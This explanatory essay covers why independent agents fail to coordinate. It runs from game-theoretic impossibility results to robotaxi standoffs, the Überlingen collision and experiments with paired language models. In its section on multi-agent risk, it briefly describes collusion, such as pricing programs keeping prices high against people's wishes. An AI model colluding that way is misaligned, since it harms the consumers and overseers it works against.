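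Success with people in one set of kitchens may not carry over to another either. Training with generated partners produced the best scores in the trial of generative models, but it earned only 4 to 17 points in cross-play when Chirra and colleagues tried it in OvercookedV2. Its self-play scores were almost as low, which suggests that the agents had mostly failed to learn the task. The cross-play scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the method would help agents that had learned it.

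## Whether coordination with every partner is possible

No test covers every possible partner, and no policy can succeed with all of them either. Suppose there are $n$ interchangeable levers, each player pulls one, and a match earns 1 point. A player who pulls lever $j$ with probability $p_j$ must give some lever a probability of at most $1/n$, because the $n$ probabilities add up to 1. A partner who always pulls that lever will match the player no more often than that. Pulling a lever at random reaches this limit, so

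$$\max_p \min_j p_j = \frac{1}{n}.$$

No policy does better on average either. Across the $n$ partners who each always pull a different lever, the player's expected scores sum to $p_1 + \dots + p_n = 1$, so every policy averages exactly $1/n$.

Preparing for the worst possible partner can give a low score with a partner who also wants to match. In the game with nine 1-point levers and one 0.9-point lever, the best expected score a player can guarantee against every partner is about 0.099, by pulling each 1-point lever with probability 0.099 and the 0.9-point lever with probability 0.11. Two players who both do this earn an average of 0.099 together. Two who always pull the 0.9-point lever earn 0.9 together, but neither is guaranteed anything with a different partner.

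### A password on the first move

Repetition helps with a stubborn partner, who never switches levers, because a newcomer can copy it.

Now suppose the game lasts 100 rounds. The partner pulls lever 7 in the first round and keeps playing only if the newcomer pulled lever 7 too. Otherwise it never pulls a lever again. A newcomer who knows this earns 100 points. One who doesn't can't explore safely, because after a wrong first guess it learns the right lever only once the partner has stopped for good. With ten levers, there are ten such partners, and the argument for a single pull applies to the whole game. Whatever policy the newcomer uses, its expected score is 10 points or less with at least one of them.

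*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives a milder example in which the partner falls back on a safe action instead of leaving. Alice earns 2 points per round if she always takes the action that Bob expects. Once she has taken the other action, she earns 1 point per round permanently. If she doesn't know which action he expects, the most she can guarantee is an average of 1.5.

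### Partners who forgive mistakes

Such partners may seem unreasonable, so Loftin and Oliehoek also consider partners who always forgive. They call Bob's strategy open-ended if, whatever Alice has done so far, taking the same action in every round from now on gives her a long-run average payoff that depends only on that action.

Even this isn't enough. They measure Alice's regret, meaning how much more she would have earned per round, in the long run, with the best single action from the start, allowing for how Bob would have reacted. In a game with $N \ge 3$ matching actions, they prove that for every learning algorithm there is an open-ended partner with whom the regret is at least

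$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. With ten actions, that is about 0.32 points per round out of a possible 1.

The proof uses a different Bob for each kind of learner. If Alice is the kind who eventually settles on one lever, Bob pulls levers at random until she has almost certainly done so. After that, he pulls the same lever as her if it is the one she was least likely to choose, and otherwise keeps pulling at random. With ten levers, she can expect little more than 0.2 points per round, although settling on her least likely lever would have earned her 1.

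If Alice never stops exploring, Bob pulls levers at random and starts to match her only after she has stayed with one lever for longer than she almost ever does. She would earn 1 point per round if she kept to any one lever, but she nearly always switches before Bob starts matching her, so she earns about 0.1. If Alice's algorithm sometimes settles on a lever and sometimes doesn't, one of the two Bobs still causes her substantial regret.

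The guarantees of older algorithms assume that Alice can judge an action within a fixed or slowly growing number of rounds. Ordinary learners can break this assumption. In fictitious play, a player chooses the best reply to everything the partner has done so far. If Bob learns this way and Alice has pulled the first of two levers 1,000 times, he will not switch to the second until she has pulled it more than 1,000 times. In a 500-round trial, the second lever would therefore seem worthless to her.

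The theorem allows arbitrary partners, so the proof can build each Bob to defeat one particular Alice, and he need not try to earn points. Bob may also be impossible to program when Alice's algorithm mixes settling with exploring. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm could succeed with every computable open-ended partner. Instead of allowing arbitrary partners, they suggest assuming that Bob adapts only when his beliefs about Alice give him a reason to.

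### Rational partners with a handshake

Coordination can fail even when every partner is rational. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) study a population in which any two members cooperate well with each other. Each member also does nearly as well, against any partner, as the best fixed action would have done against what that partner played. Because their preferences are private, two members may begin with a handshake that tells each what the other wants. If the handshake fails, a member protects its own payoff with a standard learning rule and may never reveal its preferences.

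A newcomer who doesn't know the handshake can then fail completely, even though every member is rational and cooperative. It can learn by watching members play each other, but it may have many openings to learn. A handshake of $k$ steps with $N$ actions has $N^{2k}$ possible openings, or 4,096 for four actions and three steps. If all are equally likely and the newcomer has seen half of them, it fails about 49% of the time.

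Loftin and colleagues have the newcomer imitate members only until the pair's average play is close to a good outcome, rather than for the whole game. The newcomer then commits to a fixed way of choosing its actions, picked so that the partner's best reply leaves the partner about as well off as before. A rational partner will learn to give such a reply. The number of games the newcomer must watch depends on the factor $N^{2(\tilde T+1)}$, where $N$ is the number of actions and $\tilde T$ is the number of rounds of imitation. With two actions, this factor is 4,096 for five rounds of imitation, compared with about $6 \times 10^{60}$ for a full game of 100 rounds.

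### When both players learn

The best-known positive result, from Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, depends on an assumption about beliefs. Two players repeat a game forever, and each plays a best response to private beliefs about the other's strategy. If both players' beliefs give the other's actual strategy some positive probability (a "grain of truth"), both will eventually predict the future course of play accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

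A short calculation shows why a small grain is enough for prediction. Suppose Alice gives Bob's true strategy a prior probability $w$, and that strategy involves no chance. The probabilities that she gives to his actual moves, multiplied together over all rounds, can never fall below $w$. If she gives his actual move less than an even chance in $m$ rounds, the product is below $2^{-m}$, so

$$m < \log_2 \frac{1}{w}.$$

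With $w = 1/1000$, this can happen in at most nine rounds, however long they play.

But accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good coordination. A newcomer that thinks the ten password partners are equally likely has a grain of truth, and after one wrong pull it correctly predicts that the partner will never pull again. An equilibrium can also be poor, as when both players choose Lo forever in the Hi-Lo game.

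The condition is also hard to meet when both sides learn. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that no forecasting rule works against every strategy. Suppose an opponent has two actions, Left and Right. For any rule, there is an opponent who plays Left whenever the rule gives Left a probability of 1/2 or less, and Right otherwise. Its forecast is then off by at least 1/2 in every round. Alice's beliefs therefore have to leave out some strategies, and the question is whether two players can leave out the right ones without coordinating beforehand.

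Nachbar argues mainly that caution and optimisation conflict. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game with two levers, and Alice's best plan, given her beliefs, is some deterministic plan $s$. Let $s'$ be the plan that always pulls the lever that $s$ doesn't. If Bob follows $s'$, Alice never scores. If her beliefs had allowed her to learn to predict $s'$, she would have expected this, and $s$ would not have been her best plan. So she must have been sure that Bob would not play $s'$. But $s'$ is $s$ with the levers swapped, so a cautious player who takes $s$ seriously has no obvious reason to rule out $s'$.

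The theorem applies this to any set of strategies chosen on neutral grounds, such as all those that remember at most the last ten rounds. Among other things, a neutral set doesn't depend on the payoffs and includes trivial variants of its members. In repeated games where neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, sufficiently impatient players can't have beliefs that let them predict everything in the set and also find a best response within it. These games include games of pure coordination. In some other games, including Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to meet but prefer different places, the result holds however patient the players are. In the published version, Nachbar (1997) describes the outcome as each player choosing a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the impossibility to a larger class of beliefs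 and games.

Unlike the theorem about forgiving partners, this one concerns players who both do their best. They may succeed, but caution and good reasoning can't ensure it. Success is guaranteed only if some of the agreement between them exists before the first round.

### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the set. The players can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if the program itself consults the oracle. A program might ask which of two moves it is more likely to make and then make the other. The oracle answers this question at random, so the program makes each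 move half the time.

With such beliefs, players in a known repeated game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. A variant of the method also works when they don't know the game. However, all the players have to use the same oracle, which is a strong form of prior agreement. A computer can only approximate the oracle's answers, and it can't compute how accurate its approximation is.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asks what this line of theory implies for language models. The agents in the model draw one hypothesis about the partner's strategy at random, in proportion to its current probability, and play a best response to it. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and hypothesis $g$ has probability $p(g)$, this costs at most

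$$1 - \sum_g p(g)^2$$

compared with using all the hypotheses at once. For two hypotheses at 90% and 10%, that is 0.18, and it shrinks as the agent becomes surer. Kang proves that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium in a broad class of games. The agents need to predict only what happens along the path they actually take, which avoids Nachbar's obstacle. But each agent's finite list of hypotheses must contain the partner's true strategy, and the agent must be able to tell it apart from any others that call for a different response. The experiments used copies of one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, so they don't test what happens when a stranger's strategy is missing from the list.

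Another approach is to limit the partner's memory. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, prove that low regret is impossible in general if partners can remember everything. Remembering only the last few rounds isn't a sufficient limit, because partners can use their own actions as notes. The password partner, for example, can hold its grudge forever just by remembering that it pulled nothing in the last round. Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of the past to fade. If the last $L$ rounds are the same, a difference in earlier rounds may change the probability of any action by a factor of at most

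$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{L+1}}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

For two players, one of their guarantees needs $\gamma \le 1/8$, which is a strict condition. When $L = 0$, the factor is 8/7, so a partner who pulls a lever half the time after one history can't pull it more than 57% of the time after any other. This rules out even a partner who copies the newcomer's last lever. A second guarantee covers partners who have limited memory, always keep some chance of taking each action, and change their strategy slowly. A partner who copies the last lever but occasionally pulls one at random would qualify. Both guarantees concern average performance over many rounds and don't cover the first few.

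### Almost common knowledge

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein used the electronic mail game to show that two players can fail to coordinate even after a great deal of communication. Alice and Bob each choose A or B. In the ordinary state of the world, they each earn 1 if both choose A. In a rarer special state, they each earn 1 if both choose B. If both choose the wrong action for the state, they earn nothing. If they choose differently, the one who chose B loses 2 and the other gets 0.

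Only Alice sees the state. In the special state, her computer sends a message to Bob's, which automatically sends back a confirmation. Her computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message is lost with probability $\varepsilon$. The players see only how many messages their own computer has sent.

In the ordinary state, B never earns Alice more than A, so suppose she chooses A. If Bob has received nothing, the state is almost certainly ordinary, so he chooses A too. Now suppose Alice's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message or the reply was lost, and the probability that it was the message is

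$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{2-\varepsilon} > \frac{1}{2}.$$

Bob is therefore more likely than not to choose A. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, Alice expects at most $-0.51$ from B and can't lose anything by choosing A, so she chooses A. The same reasoning applies to Bob if he has sent one confirmation and heard nothing back, and then to each player in turn for any number of messages. At this loss rate, the computers exchange about 100 messages on average in the special state, yet the players never choose B. If the state were common knowledge, both choosing B would be an equilibrium.

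Fewer messages would work better. If Alice's computer sent one message and Bob's never replied, she could choose B in the special state and he could choose B whenever the message arrived. Her expected payoff in that state would be $0.99 - 0.02 = 0.97$, and neither would want to deviate.

The failure also depends on the players not sharing losses. Suppose both lost 2 after any mismatch, as they would in a team with a shared reward. Bob could then choose B as soon as one message arrived. If Alice heard nothing back, she would expect $-0.51$ from B but about $-1$ from A, so she would still choose B. This rule is stable even with all the confirmations, but the players still need to have settled on it.

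### What makes a guarantee possible

Some remedies work only if the partner is also trying to coordinate. The table shows the best expected score a player can guarantee by pulling one of ten levers once.

| What the players have | Arbitrary partner | Partner who follows the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| ten identical levers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| one lever that pays 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.9 |
| numbers on the levers, and the rule "pull the lowest" | 0.1 | 1 |
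| one reliable message, and a rule about who sends it | 0.1 | 1 |

Numbers and messages don't help with an arbitrary partner, because the partner may ignore them. A shared learning rule helps designers use whatever structure a game has, as in the label-free coordination game, but it can't single out one of ten identical levers. If the players can try again, they can choose at random until their choices match, as in Haller and Crawford's problem. Shared culture works like the numbers if both players find the same option obvious.

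An agent needs some knowledge of what its partner might do if the partner isn't following the same rule. A minimum coverage set lists the policies the agent would need for a given class of partners, but the agent also has to find out which partner it has met before a mistake becomes permanent. Copying a stubborn partner is enough to coordinate with it, but with ten password partners, even knowing the full list guarantees only a tenth of the possible points on average. The difference between these two kinds of partner would disappear if partners forgave mistakes within a number of rounds that the agent could know in advance.

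## Miscoordination between independently built AI systems

Miscoordination can be more dangerous between vehicles than in the lever game. Two cars or two aircraft that expect different things of each other may crash, while players who choose different levers only lose a point and can often try again.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination from conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a clear objective but can't align their behaviour to achieve it. Conflict occurs when agents with different objectives fail to cooperate, for instance when they use up a common natural resource. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people don't want them to, as when competing sellers' pricing programs keep prices high.

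Two agents competing for a prize that only one can win do not share an objective in this sense. Agents are most likely to share one when a single owner sets them to work on the same job. Agents with separate owners can come close. Two driverless cars on the same road, for example, each have far more to lose from a crash than to gain from risky overtaking. But they may still have a small conflict of interest if they meet in a narrow street, since each would be better off if the other reversed out.

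### From separate training to harm

Designers who train their systems separately may give them incompatible expectations. A clash does harm only if the systems can't put it right in time. The expected harm of an encounter is therefore roughly

$$p_{\text{clash}} \times p_{\text{unrepaired}} \times H,$$

where $p_{\text{clash}}$ is the probability that the expectations clash, $p_{\text{unrepaired}}$ is the probability that a clash goes uncorrected, and $H$ is the average harm if it does. Two cars that approach each other at 50 km/h from 60 metres apart have about two seconds, while two programs that edit the same document may have hours.

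Current practice does little to reduce the first factor. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, even though these systems will soon have to interact with each other. Failures are also harder to learn from when several agents are involved, because it may be unclear whose action caused the bad outcome.

### Driverless cars that block each other

The closest thing to a documented case comes from Austin, Texas, where Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox all run driverless taxis. In October 2026, someone filmed one car from each firm stuck on a street lined with parked cars. According to that person's account, which the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 relays in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), the Waymo kept edging forward, and the Tesla Cybercab repeatedly reversed and returned without clearing the way. The outlet says the three firms'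 cars cannot communicate with each other. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, mentions earlier standoffs between two cars.

We can't tell from a video why the cars got stuck. Perhaps each predicted that another would give way, or perhaps one of them couldn't find room to reverse. The incident is therefore weak evidence of clashing conventions, though it fits the idea of miscoordination well.

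Other incidents are weaker examples of miscoordination between independently built systems. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a Waymo that turned into the wrong lane and trapped a Cybercab, a driving error that could have trapped a human driver too. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco (ABC30, *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco*, 2025). Waymo said that two of them had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn (KTVU, *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*). All three belonged to one firm, so different designs can't explain the standoff. Cars from one maker can also fail to settle who goes first, a problem that Hayler and colleagues reproduce in their narrow-tunnel game.

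### The Überlingen collision

Miscoordination can have much worse results when there is no time to repair it, as an air accident shows. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, an onboard collision-warning system. The two units exchange signals so that if one tells its crew to climb, the other tells its crew to descend.

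An air traffic controller, who could not see instructions from the aircraft's collision-avoidance systems (TCAS), told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, they received a TCAS instruction to climb. They followed the controller, while the cargo crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend. The aircraft collided less than a minute after the controller's instruction, killing all 71 people on board.

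Everyone involved wanted to avoid a collision, and the TCAS units had coordinated a workable plan, but the crews had no common rule for what to do if TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS in that case. The accident involved people, not AI systems that had learned different conventions, so it is a precedent only for the mechanism of failure. It also shows that a shared technical standard can fail if some of those involved act on instructions from outside it.

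### Experiments with language models

Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on conflicting driving conventions. One learned US practice, where cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned Indian practice, where they pull over to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both, and each chose what to do. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training.

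This shows the effect a clash can have but doesn't measure how often clashes would arise. The comparison also lacks a pair trained on the same country's practice, so the extra training itself may have caused some of the failures.

In the driving experiment, the two models had no chance to discuss what they would do. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, let their models talk as much as they needed to, within a limit of 50 turns. Two agents had to find a route through a maze of six by six squares. Each saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. Both had to agree on every move, but nobody told them how to describe squares or moves. If the shortest route has $a$ steps and the agents' last valid position is $b$ steps from the goal, they score

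$$\frac{a-b}{a}.$$

A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75, and a pair that ends up further away than it started gets a negative score.

The researchers tested each of 32 models alone with the full map, alone with both partial maps, and paired with a copy of itself. About half the models were nearly perfect with the full map. Having to combine two partial maps significantly lowered the scores of about a third of them. Working with a copy lowered the scores of almost all of them. Small models distilled from larger ones, meaning trained to imitate them, often had the largest drops.

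In one failure, two copies of Grok 3 did not notice that one was writing coordinates with the row first and the other with the column first. Their first check turned up no disagreement because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), read the same either way. They then disagreed about whether there was a wall at (1,2).

The result also depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 opened, it set out a coordinate system, fixed the starting point and asked for the missing information. When it replied, it partly copied the weaker model's looser style. Davidson and colleagues found that a single opening message from o3 could substantially improve the work of two weaker agents, even though o3 then left the conversation. o3 helped less the longer the weaker agents had talked before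 it joined.

Most of this gap also appears between copies of one model, so it has little to do with independent development. There is some evidence that pairing models from different firms adds to the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other, which a difference in skill alone would not explain. On average, the odds of a disagreement were also about 40% lower between copies than in mixed pairs.

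The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer coding agents from different firms have since cooperated well in OvercookedV2. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to current systems. The Grok example will probably stay relevant longer, because two fluent agents can still mean different things by "(1,2)".

### Agents that share a codebase

Software development has the same structure as the maze if each agent sees only some of the files. Davidson and colleagues note that such agents have to agree on where new files go, how to write the code and which versions of shared packages to use. They also cite earlier research which found that poor communication and conflicting behaviour were an important cause of failure in teams of agents doing mathematics and coding. This matters in practice because programming tools such as Cursor already combine agents built on different companies' models,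 as Hayler and colleagues mention.

One agent might change a function to return a time in seconds while another writes new code that expects milliseconds. Each agent's own tests may pass, and the error appears only when someone combines the two pieces. A good test of the combined program will catch it with little effort. If nobody runs one, the program may set a time limit of 30 milliseconds where it needs 30 seconds.

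One remedy is to put a single agent in charge. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) propose a manager agent that divides a project into tasks, assigns them to people and programs, and changes the plan when something goes wrong. They tested GPT-5-based managers on 20 simulated projects. The managers could reach the goal, keep to the constraints or finish quickly, but struggled to do all three at once. A manager also needs authority over every worker, which is easier to arrange within one firm than across several.

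### Common protocols and traffic rules

Protocols for agents already exist, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent. But Davidson and colleagues argue that nobody can specify a protocol in advance for every situation or enforce one on agents that belong to many different parties.

The second objection is weaker on the road, where a government can make a permit conditional on following a rule. The first is also weaker than it seems, because traffic law prevents many collisions without covering every case. On a narrow street, for example, a rule could require the car nearer to a passing place to reverse. Both cars would need to recognise the same passing places, and the rule would need a way to break ties.

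A standard message format is not enough. The two copies of Grok could have exchanged valid messages and still mixed up rows and columns. Hammond and colleagues make the related point that agents need a common understanding of how their messages connect to the world, even if they use different tools to act in it.

### Testing across firms

Firms could test their systems together before release, which amounts to measuring cross-play on the road or in a simulator. With $n$ firms there are

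$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs to test. Three firms make three pairs and ten make 45. Tests of pairs would miss a standoff that needs three cars, and ten firms make 120 groups of three. Every software update by one of the ten firms would call for new tests with the other nine. Firms would also have to let competitors' engineers learn something about unreleased software.

As with populations of language models, tests with a few agents may not predict how a large group will behave. Testing different firms' systems together would probably catch frequent, simple clashes, such as two cars that both wait at a junction, more reliably than rare ones.

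### Stopping, and calling for help

When a self-driving car doesn't know what to do, stopping is often safe. But if two cars each stop until the other moves, neither ever will. Random waiting times would usually fix this. If each car waits a random whole number of seconds from one to ten, they choose the same number only one time in ten. Otherwise, the car with the longer wait sees the other move and stays put. Stopping also causes much more serious problems when many cars do it together.

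A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how serious the consequences can be. Over 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

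Handing the decision to a person works only if someone is available and the connection holds. The same power cut disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points to the danger of cars losing contact with the staff who help them remotely. Even with a perfect connection, 50 people who each needed two minutes per car would take an hour to deal with 1,500 cars.

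### Using the same system everywhere

If all cars ran the same software, they would at least have the same conventions. Suppose cars meet at random and firm $i$ owns a share $s_i$ of them. Two cars that meet then come from different firms with probability

$$1 - \sum_i s_i^2.$$

If three firms supply 50%, 30% and 20% of AI systems, two systems chosen at random have a 62% chance of coming from different firms. If the shares are 90%, 5% and 5%, the chance falls to 18.5%. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same underlying model may reason about each other more easily.

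But cars that share software also share its faults. Suppose a power cut has a 1% chance of freezing any given system. If ten equally large fleets use independent systems, at least half of all cars freeze in about one power cut in 40 million. If all ten use one system, every car freezes in one power cut in a hundred. The average number of frozen cars is the same, but the city is far more likely to lose its taxis all at once. (Real systems would not be fully independent, because their designers use similar methods and data.)

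The San Francisco power cut was a failure of this kind, as was an incident in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that over a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis froze simultaneously, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours. Common rules for the few situations where cars have to agree would keep much of the benefit of sameness, while firms could still build everything else differently.

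### How serious the risk is

There is a good argument that miscoordination will remain a minor problem. If agents want the same outcome, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, because none of them gains by lying or by doing something else. Firms also have a reason to agree on standards, since a crash hurts all of them. Hammond and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, but they think conflict and collusion could get worse as capabilities improve.

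The argument is strongest when agents have time to talk. They still have to notice that there is something to agree on, which the two copies of Grok did not do at first. They also need a rule about who decides, because if two cars both announce that they will go first, they still conflict. In some situations, there is no time for an exchange, or it would take more resources than it is worth. Firms that all want a standard may each prefer their own, so choosing one is a coordination problem with a conflict of interest.

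Clashes between different firms' driverless cars have caused little known harm so far. The Austin standoff blocked a street, while the ambulance delay in San Francisco involved only Waymo's cars. On this evidence, faults that affect a whole fleet at once currently do more harm, and putting every car on one system just to prevent standoffs would be a mistake. But different firms' cars have had few chances to clash. In October 2026, according to 快科技, Austin was the only city in the world where all three firms' taxis shared the streets, and the third firm's service had opened to the public only the month before.
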